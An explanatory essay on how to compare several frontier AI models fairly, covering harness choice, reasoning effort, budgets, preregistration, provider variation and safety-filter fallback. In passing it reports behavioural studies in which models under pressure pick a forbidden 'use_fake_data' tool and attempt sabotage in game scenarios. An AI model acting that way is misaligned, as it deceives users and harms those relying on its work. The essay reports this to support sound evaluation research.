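# Comparing several frontier models on the same evaluation: design, run manifests and reporting

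## What a comparison of several models is, and what it can claim

In a multi-model comparison, an evaluator gives several AI models the same test and reports how their results differ. AI developers publish such comparisons when they release a model, government institutes and independent testers run their own, and companies consult both when deciding what to buy. Most of the models are language models, which take in and produce text, and most of the attention goes to frontier models, the most capable of their day. The tests range from sets of exam questions to tasks in which a model uses software tools for hours.

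Suppose that four models score 75, 72, 70 and 68 per cent on the same test. The first model may be the best and the last the worst, but there are four possible explanations for gaps like these, and we cannot tell from the percentages alone which one holds.

The models may really differ. If the test consists of chemistry questions, the first model may be better at chemistry. Readers of a results table tend to assume this explanation, but the evaluator has to support it with evidence.

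Scores can also differ because the set-ups did, with one model given better instructions, more tools or more time. This happens easily when somebody collects published scores into a table. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the researcher who wrote OpenAI's critique of the programming test SWE-bench Verified, traces how Anthropic changed its procedure for running its Claude models on that test. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it three tools, including a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and turned off reasoning (the working that a model can write out before it answers). For Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged the results of 25 attempts. A trend line through those scores would reflect changes in the method as well as progress in the models.

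Scoring can also treat models unequally. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions with four options each. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the usual way to score it, in which a short program searches the model's output for the chosen letter. A model that phrases its answer in a way the program does not recognise loses the mark even if it chose the right option. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it counted a failed connection as a wrong answer, and some hosts' scores fell substantially for that reason alone.

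Finally, chance affects the scores. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can pass a question once and fail it the next time. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model, on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and degrees of randomness. The averages ran from 74 to 80 per cent, and the differences were not statistically significant. Repeated runs of the same implementation varied about as much. This six-point spread from a single model is nearly as large as the seven-point gap between first and last place in the example. On a test of 198 questions, the gap between 75 and 72 per cent is about six questions.

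These explanations can all be true at once, to varying degrees. Most of the method of comparing models is for telling the explanations apart. The evaluator holds the set-up constant, confirms which model actually answered, scores every output by the same rule, and calculates how large a gap chance could produce.

### One item from prompt to score

An *item* is one question or task in an evaluation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a customer's request to book a flight. This item consists of the customer's message, the airline's rules, a database of flights and a condition for success.

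The model on its own can only produce text. The software around it, the *harness* (often called a scaffold), builds the prompt from the instructions, the rules and the message, and lists the available tools, such as a flight search and a booking function. The model first outputs a call to the search tool. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a closing message or the harness stops the loop at a limit on steps, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

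A *grader* then turns the result into a score. The grader may be a program, a person or another model, known as a model judge. As Anthropic points out, success in a flight-booking task depends on whether a reservation exists in the database, not on whether the closing message reads "Your flight has been booked". A program can check the database, but a person or a model judge has to assess whether the tone suited an angry customer. Graders also make mistakes. On one flight-booking item, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the item's author had foreseen, and the grader marked it as a failure.

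A *trial* is one pass from prompt to score. Because outputs vary, evaluators often give each item several trials. A *run* is one execution of the whole evaluation on one *configuration*, which is the model version together with its settings, harness, tools, budget and safeguards (the filters and blocks that a developer puts around a model to prevent misuse). If the test in the example has 100 items with five trials each, every run contains 500 trials, and the figure of 75 per cent is the average of 500 ones and zeros. That figure applies to the configuration, and using the model's name as shorthand for the configuration is convenient but often misleading.

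Usage varies between reports. Anthropic calls an item a task and distinguishes the "agent harness", which is the harness described here, from the "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that runs and scores the whole test. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations, which is broader than a run in the sense used above.

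### Capability tests and behavioural tests

The flight-booking item tests a capability, meaning whether the model can do something. Other tests measure behaviour, meaning what the model does when it could do something else. Specialists call such tendencies propensities, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a propensity as what a system "*tends* to do". The items of a behavioural test are often *scenarios*, constructed situations in which the model can behave well or badly.

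A higher score is better in a capability test but may be worse in a behavioural one. PropensityBench, which Scale AI publishes, puts models under pressure and offers them a tool they should not use, whose name in one version is as plain as "use_fake_data". The score is the model's failure rate, so if the 75, 72, 70 and 68 came from this test, the first model would be the worst of the four. A capability test cannot replace this one. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al., 2026) found that models under pressure frequently chose high-risk tools even though they lacked the capability to carry out such actions unaided.

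With some tendencies, both ends of the scale are bad. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50 per cent, and $500 with a probability of 1 per cent. On average these options pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless model goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, and both do worse than a model in between. The standard formula for a capability cannot express this. It gives the probability of success on an item as

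P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty, a the steepness of the curve, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the item, and A scales the peak to 1. The first curve rises with θ and the second falls, so their product peaks midway between the limits. If too much of the tendency never does harm, u goes to infinity, the second curve flattens to 1, and the formula reduces to the capability formula.

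An evaluator who reports behaviour therefore has to state whether more or less of each behaviour is better, and should think carefully before averaging across behaviours. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) used software that modifies games to draw out social behaviour, and ran five models through 204 scenarios, three trials each. On average, the models attempted cooperation in 79.6 per cent of episodes and sabotage in 43.1 per cent. A single score combining the two would be meaningless unless someone had first decided whether each behaviour should raise or lower it.

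Refusals also mean different things in capability and behavioural tests. When a model declines a capability item, the score understates what it can do, but in a behavioural test the refusal may be the finding that matters. Gu and colleagues left Claude out of their comparison because of refusals. This kept refusals from distorting their rates, but the comparison doesn't show how a model that refuses differs from the five that took part.

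### Three kinds of claim

The same procedure can serve different purposes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026 as guidance for outside evaluators, distinguishes three kinds of claim and matches each to a set-up. In the table, "elicitation" means drawing out a capability or behaviour that a plain run might not reveal.

| Claim | Set-up it needs | What to publish with the result |
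|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can complete tasks of this type | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Harness, tools, effort and cost, and why the set-up is a credible stand-in for the capability claimed |
| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B under shared conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared set-up, its cost and its known limitations |
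| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a given attack | The strongest credible attack for a stated type of adversary | Safeguards tested, method of attack, harness and budget |

An evaluator can also compare models with each in the set-up that suits it best. OpenAI accepts this but wants the result labelled as a strong-elicitation comparison, because any gap in scores then reflects the harnesses as well as the models.

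OpenAI has a stake in these comparisons because it sells some of the models under test, and the shared harness it suggests for coding tests is its own product, Codex CLI. But the division doesn't rest on OpenAI's word alone. Epoch AI makes much the same one, with a standardised scaffold for comparing models and leading commercial products for finding out what the frontier can do. The International Network holds that scoring must always be the same for every model, but that how strictly prompts and settings are equalised should depend on the goal.

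Behavioural tests fit the scheme only in part. OpenAI leaves claims about propensities open in a footnote, and the International Network puts them outside the scope of its document. The controlled comparison carries over fairly well, since an evaluator can still report that model A did something in more of the scenarios than model B under the same conditions. Strong elicitation is harder to apply. A scenario built to provoke sabotage can show that a model will commit it under provocation, but the rate depends on how hard the evaluator pushed, so it should not be read as a forecast of what the model does in ordinary use. In the games for which Gu and colleagues had a matched control version, their interventions raised the rate of attempts by 10.9 per cent on average.

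### Choosing the claim before the first run

The four scores could instead come from tasks in which a model must break into a simulated computer network. All four models would run in the same harness, with a budget of 10 million tokens per trial and their safeguards switched off.

If the gaps are larger than chance would produce, these data support a controlled comparison: in this harness and at this budget, the first model completed more of the tasks than the fourth. The fourth model's 68 per cent is only a lower bound on what it can complete, because a larger budget may raise the score. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no levelling off at the highest budget tried. Even the order of the models could change in another harness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does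 better on long cyber tasks when the harness uses compaction, a method of preserving the relevant context as a session grows. In a shared harness without compaction, such a model's score would be valid for the comparison but would underestimate its capability. The data provide no evidence about safeguards, because the evaluator had turned them off.

The three claims require incompatible set-ups, and later analysis cannot correct for having used the wrong one. An evaluator who discovers afterwards that the client wanted a capability estimate has to run the test again.

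A second reason to choose early is that the scoring rule can decide which model wins. For example, two models might each get three trials on every item. Model A always solves the same 60 per cent of the items and never solves the rest, while Model B has a 50 per cent chance of solving any item on each trial. If an item counts as solved when at least one trial succeeds, B is expected to win by 87.5 per cent to 60. If all three trials must succeed, A is expected to win by 60 per cent to 12.5. Both rules are in common use, and Anthropic ties the choice to the purpose, with the lenient rule for tools where one success is enough and the strict rule for agents whose users expect the same reliability every time. Settling the purpose first therefore fixes the rule before the evaluator sees the scores.

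Evaluators also need to decide whether their claim covers only the questions in the test or the larger population of similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute, treats accuracy on the two as separate measures. A model can lead on the 100 questions in the test even when there is only weak evidence that it would lead on similar ones.

The International Network therefore asks evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. It regards preregistration as best practice, meaning that the team documents, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it starts work with the model. For the network-intrusion test, the preregistered claim might be: "In harness H, with 10 million tokens per trial and safeguards off, model A completes a larger share of these 100 tasks than model B, averaged over five trials."

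## Deciding what to hold equal across models

The claim preregistered for the network-intrusion test specifies the same harness, budget and number of trials for every model. Identical settings can still favor some models, because a model trained to work in a different kind of harness starts at a disadvantage and a model that writes concisely can do more with 10 million tokens. For each design choice, the evaluator has to decide whether to give every model the same setting or the same opportunity to do well.

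### What equality could mean for each setting

Equal prompts could mean the same words for every model, or words that suit each model equally well. Running every model through the same test software doesn't guarantee the same words. OpenAI's simple-evals, for example, opens with "You are a helpful assistant" for older GPT models, gives Claude 3 Opus a much longer introduction and gives reasoning models none. Prompts and settings also vary between implementations of the same test. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, including simple-evals, and found that no two had the same prompt and default settings.

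For current models, the prompt's wording may not matter much on a test like this. Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss under different prompts, the 74 to 80 per cent mentioned earlier, differed by no more than chance could explain. Older models could be far more sensitive to the implementation. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, in one harness and 48.8 in another. On question-and-answer tests, using one sensible prompt for every model is now usually safe, and a small trial with a second wording will show when it is not.

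Reasoning effort is harder to equalise. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, with levels such as "low" and "high". Each developer chooses its own level names, which don't correspond to fixed amounts of computation. "High" is the top of three levels on OpenAI's gpt-oss, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has two levels above it. There is even less reason to expect "high" to mean the same amount of computation on models from different companies. An evaluator can match models by the tokens or money they use, or run each model at its highest level.

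An evaluator can't assume that every model performs best at its highest reasoning level. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that more effort generally improves performance, at a higher cost and to a degree that varies by subject. But Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine tests of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and found that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Those models are at least a year old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones. The highest level may also be one that customers can't buy. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a score of 5.5 per cent on a test called ExploitBench and later changed it to 11.5 per cent, a result from a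 reasoning level that Sol does not offer commercially.

An evaluator can set a budget in tokens, minutes or dollars, and fixing one of these leaves the other two free to vary. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the amount of text in 10 million tokens varies by model. A time limit penalises a model whose host is slow that day. A money limit comes closest to what a buyer or an attacker cares about, but it depends on price lists. The Next Web puts Astra's price at two and a half times Sol's, so a fixed sum buys two and a half times as many tokens from Sol. If OpenAI changed its prices, the results of the comparison would change even though neither model had.

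Running every model at several budgets avoids having to pick one and shows whether the models' ranking depends on the budget. This needn't take much more compute. If the harness records how many tokens had been used at each success, a single run with a limit of 100 million tokens also gives the score at 10 million, as long as the model doesn't pace itself to a known limit.

Which model wins can depend on whether the number of attempts or the budget is held equal. Suppose that model A succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts, which cost $6 each, and model B succeeds in 30 per cent, at $2 each. With one attempt per item, A wins by 60 per cent to 30. With $6 per item, B gets three attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so B wins narrowly. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of one success is c/p, which is $10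 for A and $6.67 for B. OpenAI suggests that evaluators consider reporting this figure next to the success rate where they can measure success across repeated attempts. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever the item. It is misleading for a model that always solves some items and never solves the rest, because repeated attempts gain nothing.

Tuning is the work of adjusting prompts and settings until a model does well. To hold it equal, an evaluator could spend the same number of hours on every model, make the same number of revisions, or continue with each model until the gains stop. Work done before the comparison also counts as tuning. Somebody who develops prompts on one model and then runs them on three others has tuned for the first model only, even though all four receive identical prompts. The International Network wants evaluators to record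 each revision, the reason for it and its effect, as well as the settings they discarded.

In a behavioural test, tuning the scenarios separately for each model invalidates the comparison. If the evaluator rewrites a scenario until model A commits sabotage, and then rewrites it differently for model B, the two sabotage rates partly measure how hard the evaluator tried with each model. It is better to develop the scenarios on a model outside the comparison and then keep them fixed. The harness matters too. OpenAI cautions that a harness that supports longer work may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to watch for.

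### Shared harness or tailored harness

People who compare models disagree most about the harness, and in 2026 the disagreement was sharpest over ARC-AGI-3. This test uses unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The model must work out the rules and the goal by trial, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, tries to give every test-taker, human or machine, the same procedure. Its standard harness therefore has a minimal interface, favours no developer and supplies no extra tools such as code execution.

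A shared harness gives every model the same prompts, tools and memory, so these cannot by themselves explain a gap between models. ARC Prize also wants to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence that went into a task-specific harness, according to the news site The Decoder's report on the ARC-AGI-3 paper. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game with a harness handcrafted for that game, and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The first score would have been a poor guide to how the model handles new games, which is what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure.

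OpenAI made the opposing case in July 2026, after Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the test and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.4 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to how the harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game afresh on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and Sol lost track of its early moves.

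OpenAI then ran Sol in a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it (compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product and had an interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and sells them that way.

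François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings open to every customer. He conceded that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. His distinction keeps knowledge of the test out of the harness and would have excluded the harness that scored 97.1 per cent. But it also depends on why a company developed a feature, which outsiders can't easily check.

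The scores behind the headline claim that Sol beats Claude Opus 5 don't establish which model is better, because they came from different games and different harnesses. Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games in OpenAI's harness. Opus 5's 30.2 per cent was an official score, which ARC Prize bases on a separate, semi-private set of games.

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for both on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness retains the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

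| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

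The figures most people quoted, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are the best for each harness and come from different effort levels. At max effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter, a gap of 36 points on the same games, and the higher score cost about a third less. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at max effort in the standard harness.

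In the table, standard harness scores range from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on the reasoning effort level, and "none" scores higher than "low". In the Provider Adapter, the level hardly affects the score. Higher effort also tended to cost less, perhaps because a model that understands a game early needs fewer turns. An effort level is therefore a poor substitute for a budget. ARC Prize's testing policy allows $10,000 for a single run, but all twelve costs in the table exceed that. A cap makes budgets equal only if the tester applies it to every model; otherwise, the tester should report where it wasn't applied.

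Many reports compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which reduces its lead from 92 points to 55.

ARC Prize regards the two harnesses as measuring different things and now publishes both results with labels. The standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. I think the standard harness also had a practical advantage, because its scores left room for differences between models. When a model scores between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting, the test can no longer distinguish it from a better one.

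The International Network's rule is that scoring must always match across models, while prompts and settings must match as far as the purpose requires. Scoring must match because, if a different grader judges each model, a gap in scores may come from the graders. Prompts can differ because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one. For ARC-AGI-3, the rule supports using the standard harness to rank models and the Provider Adapter to estimate what Astra can achieve. The Network's guidance mostly leaves tests of tool-using agents to other documents, although the Network considers many of its practices applicable to them.

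### Why no single harness is neutral

Changing the harness can raise one model's score and lower another's, so a ranking from one harness may not hold in another. Batzner and colleagues examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's scores on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had each run in two harnesses, CORE-Agent and Anthropic's commercial product Claude Code. Claude Code was cheaper for both models, but it substantially raised the accuracy of one and lowered that of the other. Anthropic makes both models and Claude Code, so even a developer's own harness doesn't reliably get the highest accuracy from its models.

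Statisticians call this an interaction. Let S(m, h) be the score of model m in harness h. The gap between models A and B in that harness is

D(h) = S(A, h) − S(B, h).

If a change of harness adds the same number of points to both models, the gap D between them stays the same. Suppose instead that A scores 50 and B scores 55 in the first harness, while A scores 60 and B scores 45 in the second. B leads by 5 points in the first harness and A leads by 15 in the second. Neither gap is the true one, because a model has no score on an agent task without a harness. Averaging the two gives A a lead of 5 points, but adding a third harness could change that average.

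Even a minimal harness favours some models over others. ARC Prize's standard harness favours models that write good notes for themselves over models that rely on retained reasoning. Using it is a choice about what to measure, though it may be the right one.

The effects are large enough to matter in ordinary comparisons. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone makes a difference of up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. These maxima don't show whether the two models would swap ranks, but each is larger than the seven-point gap between first and last in the four-model example. However, Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks optimising for the test itself.

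An evaluator who can afford it should run every model in at least two harnesses, chosen in advance. If model A leads in both, that strengthens the claim that it is better at these tasks. If a different model leads in each, the report has to give both gaps and name the harness for each. Costs vary widely. Kapoor and Stroebl's 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each, whereas one run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost up to $49,791.

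### When the set-up changes between models

Comparisons often continue for years, and the tests change along the way. METR, a research organisation, estimates the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes a person, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. For estimates it reports together, METR uses the same tasks, scoring and statistical method, with a small set of reusable harnesses. It later expanded its tasks and moved from the Vivaria software framework to Inspect. According to OpenAI, METR reported the change as Time Horizon 1.1 and re-evaluated models in the new set-up.

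The repeat runs are necessary to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the set-up. If the old model scored 50 per cent in the old set-up and the new model scores 70 per cent in the new one, the gap is 20 points. If the old model scores 58 per cent when the evaluator runs it again in the new set-up, the change of set-up accounts for 8 of those points, and the models differ by 12 points in the new set-up.

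This only works while the old model is still available. If its developer has withdrawn it, the evaluator can run the new model in the old set-up instead, as long as the old tasks and software still work. If neither is possible, the evaluator should not plot the two scores on the same trend line.

### What to fix in writing beforehand

So many defensible choices make it easy to pick a preferred result. ARC Prize's table lists twelve scores for Astra, each from a single run. According to The Next Web, the draft of OpenAI's launch post sent to journalists gave 98.6 per cent for ARC-AGI-3, which matches the score at max effort, and the live post gave 99.99 per cent. Companies often revise figures shortly before a launch for innocent reasons. But taking the best of six scores favours the luckiest run, and a plan that named one effort level in advance would have removed the choice.

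Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for preregistering an evaluation's goals, design and project plan. They borrow the idea from medicine and psychology, where researchers had withheld unwelcome results or chosen the analysis that best supported their hypothesis. They see the same incentives in AI, where a developer can report only the tests on which its model does well, or compare it with rivals only where the results are favourable.

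The plan should name one main comparison and specify its harness, the effort level for each model and the measure that decides the result. Other comparisons can be included if they are labelled as secondary. The plan should also state the number of attempts, the budget in a single unit, and what happens when a model reaches its limit. For the intrusion test, a model that has used 10 million tokens without success could fail the trial.

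Exclusions also need rules, because omitting items can change a score noticeably. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70 per cent of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere between about 67 and 71 per cent. The safest rule is to drop a faulty item for every model, for reasons unrelated to which models solved it. Technical failures such as timeouts need particular caution. ARC Prize finds that timeouts are more common at higher reasoning levels, so discarding timed-out trials could remove the hardest items from the scores of the models that reason longest.

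The evaluator also has to keep the items used for tuning separate from those used for the final test. Otherwise the prompts may become fitted to the test questions, and the score will overstate how well the model does on others. The International Network calls overlap between the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out capabilities. It recommends three sets with no shared items: two to five items for observing how the models behave, 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final evaluation, which nobody should look at during tuning.

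These proportions would leave perhaps 24 of the intrusion test's 100 tasks for the final comparison. Each task would then be worth more than four percentage points, which is more than the gap between the first two models. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more. The evaluator could therefore write 20 more tasks for tuning, give each model the same number of prompt revisions on them, and save all 100 original tasks for the final run.

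Plans may change during an evaluation, for example because the harness has a fault or a developer withdraws a model. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to return to an earlier stage if they document and justify each departure from the registered plan. For the intrusion test, the record might give the date, the fault in the harness, the trials it affected and whether the evaluator had seen any scores before deciding to repeat those trials.

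## Establishing which model was tested

The intrusion test is meant to compare model A with model B, but the evaluator can usually only send a company a request naming a model, and the company decides which model answers.

One model can have several names. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models. The difference is that Fable 5 has extra filters against misuse. Responses under the Fable 5 name can also come from more than one model, because when a filter stops a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead.

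### From the request to the weights

The path is longest for open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produced) anyone can download. Many companies, called providers, run the same open model and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which takes requests from the harness and returns the model's output.

The harness first has to put each request into a format that the API accepts. Most providers accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so the same code can reach many models, but the format can leave out something a model needs. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, reports that its M2 model scored 87 on Tau², a version of the customer-service test tau-bench, when the harness sent the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, and 64 when it didn't. Leaving out the reasoning also lowered the model's score by 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web-research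 test, but by only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

Lost reasoning is the more direct cause of the 23-point gap, which Epoch AI describes as a difference between MiniMax's own interface and Chat Completions. Chat Completions has no way to send the reasoning back, and MiniMax notes that many applications also drop it when they use Anthropic's interface, which supports it. The figures come from a MiniMax post that recommends the company's own API, but the explanation fits what OpenAI found about discarded reasoning on ARC-AGI-3.

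The request may then go to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which forwards it to one of many providers and can lose part of it on the way. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss through OpenRouter, the reasoning-effort setting did not reach Amazon Bedrock correctly, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who used only that route might have concluded that effort makes no difference to gpt-oss.

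Providers set their own limits and defaults. Some cut off responses below the length they advertise, which matters because gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond. Some quantise the weights to save memory, for example by storing each number in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. Others add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) or ignore the requested temperature, which controls randomness. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, classified 36 services that offered one of two open models. Ten used 4-bit weights, documented a system prompt of their own or ignored the temperature.

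Finally, an inference engine runs the weights on the provider's chips. It uses a chat template to turn the conversation into one string of text, with markers that show who is speaking. If the template is faulty, the model receives a format it was not trained on. Even the way a provider divides a model among its chips has a small, measurable effect, according to Epoch AI.

### One model at fifteen providers

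Epoch AI measured the combined effect by running open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers with everything else unchanged. It averaged four runs per provider and retried failed requests up to three times. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart of results for the Chinese model GLM-4.6 from 15 providers. Together and Fireworks scored about 80 per cent, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40.

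This doesn't show that the worst providers ran a different model, because failed requests counted as wrong answers, and both Mancer and AtlasCloud returned empty or cut-off responses. If a model gets 80 per cent of questions right but half of its responses go missing, it scores 40 per cent even though its weights are unchanged. Fireworks did well through its own API, but through OpenRouter it also returned empty and cut-off responses, and it rejected requests for exceeding its rate limit. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it reports a score on its public results pages.

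Providers also served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than Qwen3, an older and more established model. Serving bugs are common after a release and disappear over time, so they are most likely to affect evaluations run in a model's first week.

The developer's own API can serve as a reference, but Epoch AI warns that it often comes with weaker data security guarantees, which is a problem for private tests. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

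### When a second model answers

The substitution is official and documented for Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter *The Batch*, explains that filters screen each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Anthropic's applications, including Claude Code, a flagged prompt goes automatically to Opus 4.8. Through the API, the evaluator gets a refusal unless they have switched on that fallback.

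This choice can greatly change a model's score. Vals AI, another testing company, ran Fable 5 with fallback and published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA-Diamond, the model scored 93.18 per cent and ranked second with fallback, but scored 55.56 per cent and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. If both scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40 per cent of the correct answers in the fallback run. Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent, so a reader who saw only the index would have missed the drop on GPQA-Diamond.

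A score with fallback mixes two models:

S = (1 − f)A + fB,

where f is the share of items that the second model answers, A is the first model's accuracy on the items it keeps, and B is the second model's accuracy on the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Artificial Analysis gives S as 53 per cent and f as 9 per cent. Without B, we can say only that Fable 5 itself answered between 44 and 53 per cent of the whole exam correctly. Had it answered every question, its score could have been anywhere from 44 to 62.

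The blend also distorts the comparison with Opus 4.8, which scored just over 7 points lower. Opus 4.8 answered the items that Fable 5 handed over in both runs, so any difference on those items is due to chance. Apart from chance, the whole lead comes from the other 91 per cent of items, where it is closer to 8 points.

An evaluator could drop the flagged items for every model. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported such a comparison. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help, it passed 22.8 per cent, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 per cent and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 per cent. This compares the models fairly on those tasks, but it leaves out the subjects that the filters block. The intrusion test might have no items left, since Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. If the evaluator left fallback on, the row labelled "Fable 5" would mostly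 contain Opus 4.8's results.

A score with fallback is reasonable for buyers, because it describes what they would receive. But it is a poor estimate of what Fable 5's weights can do, and it should count as a separate configuration. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis used the label "with Opus 4.8 fallback", which names both models. By July it was also using ["with fallback"](Artificial Analysis), which doesn't identify the second model.

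The switch is easy to miss in the data. Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason, so a harness that checks only for errors will pass the refusal to the grader as if it were an answer. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that when fallback is on, the response contains a marker at each point where the model changed. Claude Code records the change in a log event separate from the answer.

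How requests are sent can also affect which model answers. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the Inspect framework, notes that Inspect records which model produced each output. But the fallback option works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and in batch mode, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning. The same evaluation code can therefore collect answers from Opus 4.8 in one setup and refusals in another.

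Filters also change between versions. Anthropic reports that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 block fewer harmless requests than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Detecting a substitution that nobody announced

A provider could also save money by secretly answering with a cheaper model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the main methods of detecting this, mostly on open models from 2024.

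| Method | What Cai and colleagues found | Can an outsider use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's writing | About 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, at telling a model from its 8-bit version | Only with outputs known to be genuine |
| Ask the model what it is | It gives its family and developer but rarely its size or precision, and a system prompt can change the answer | Yes, but the answer proves little |
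| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on MMLU at full precision and 77.8 in 8 bits | Yes, against published scores |
| Compare many outputs statistically | The test missed a mixture in which 20 per cent of outputs came from an 8-bit version | Only with outputs known to be genuine |
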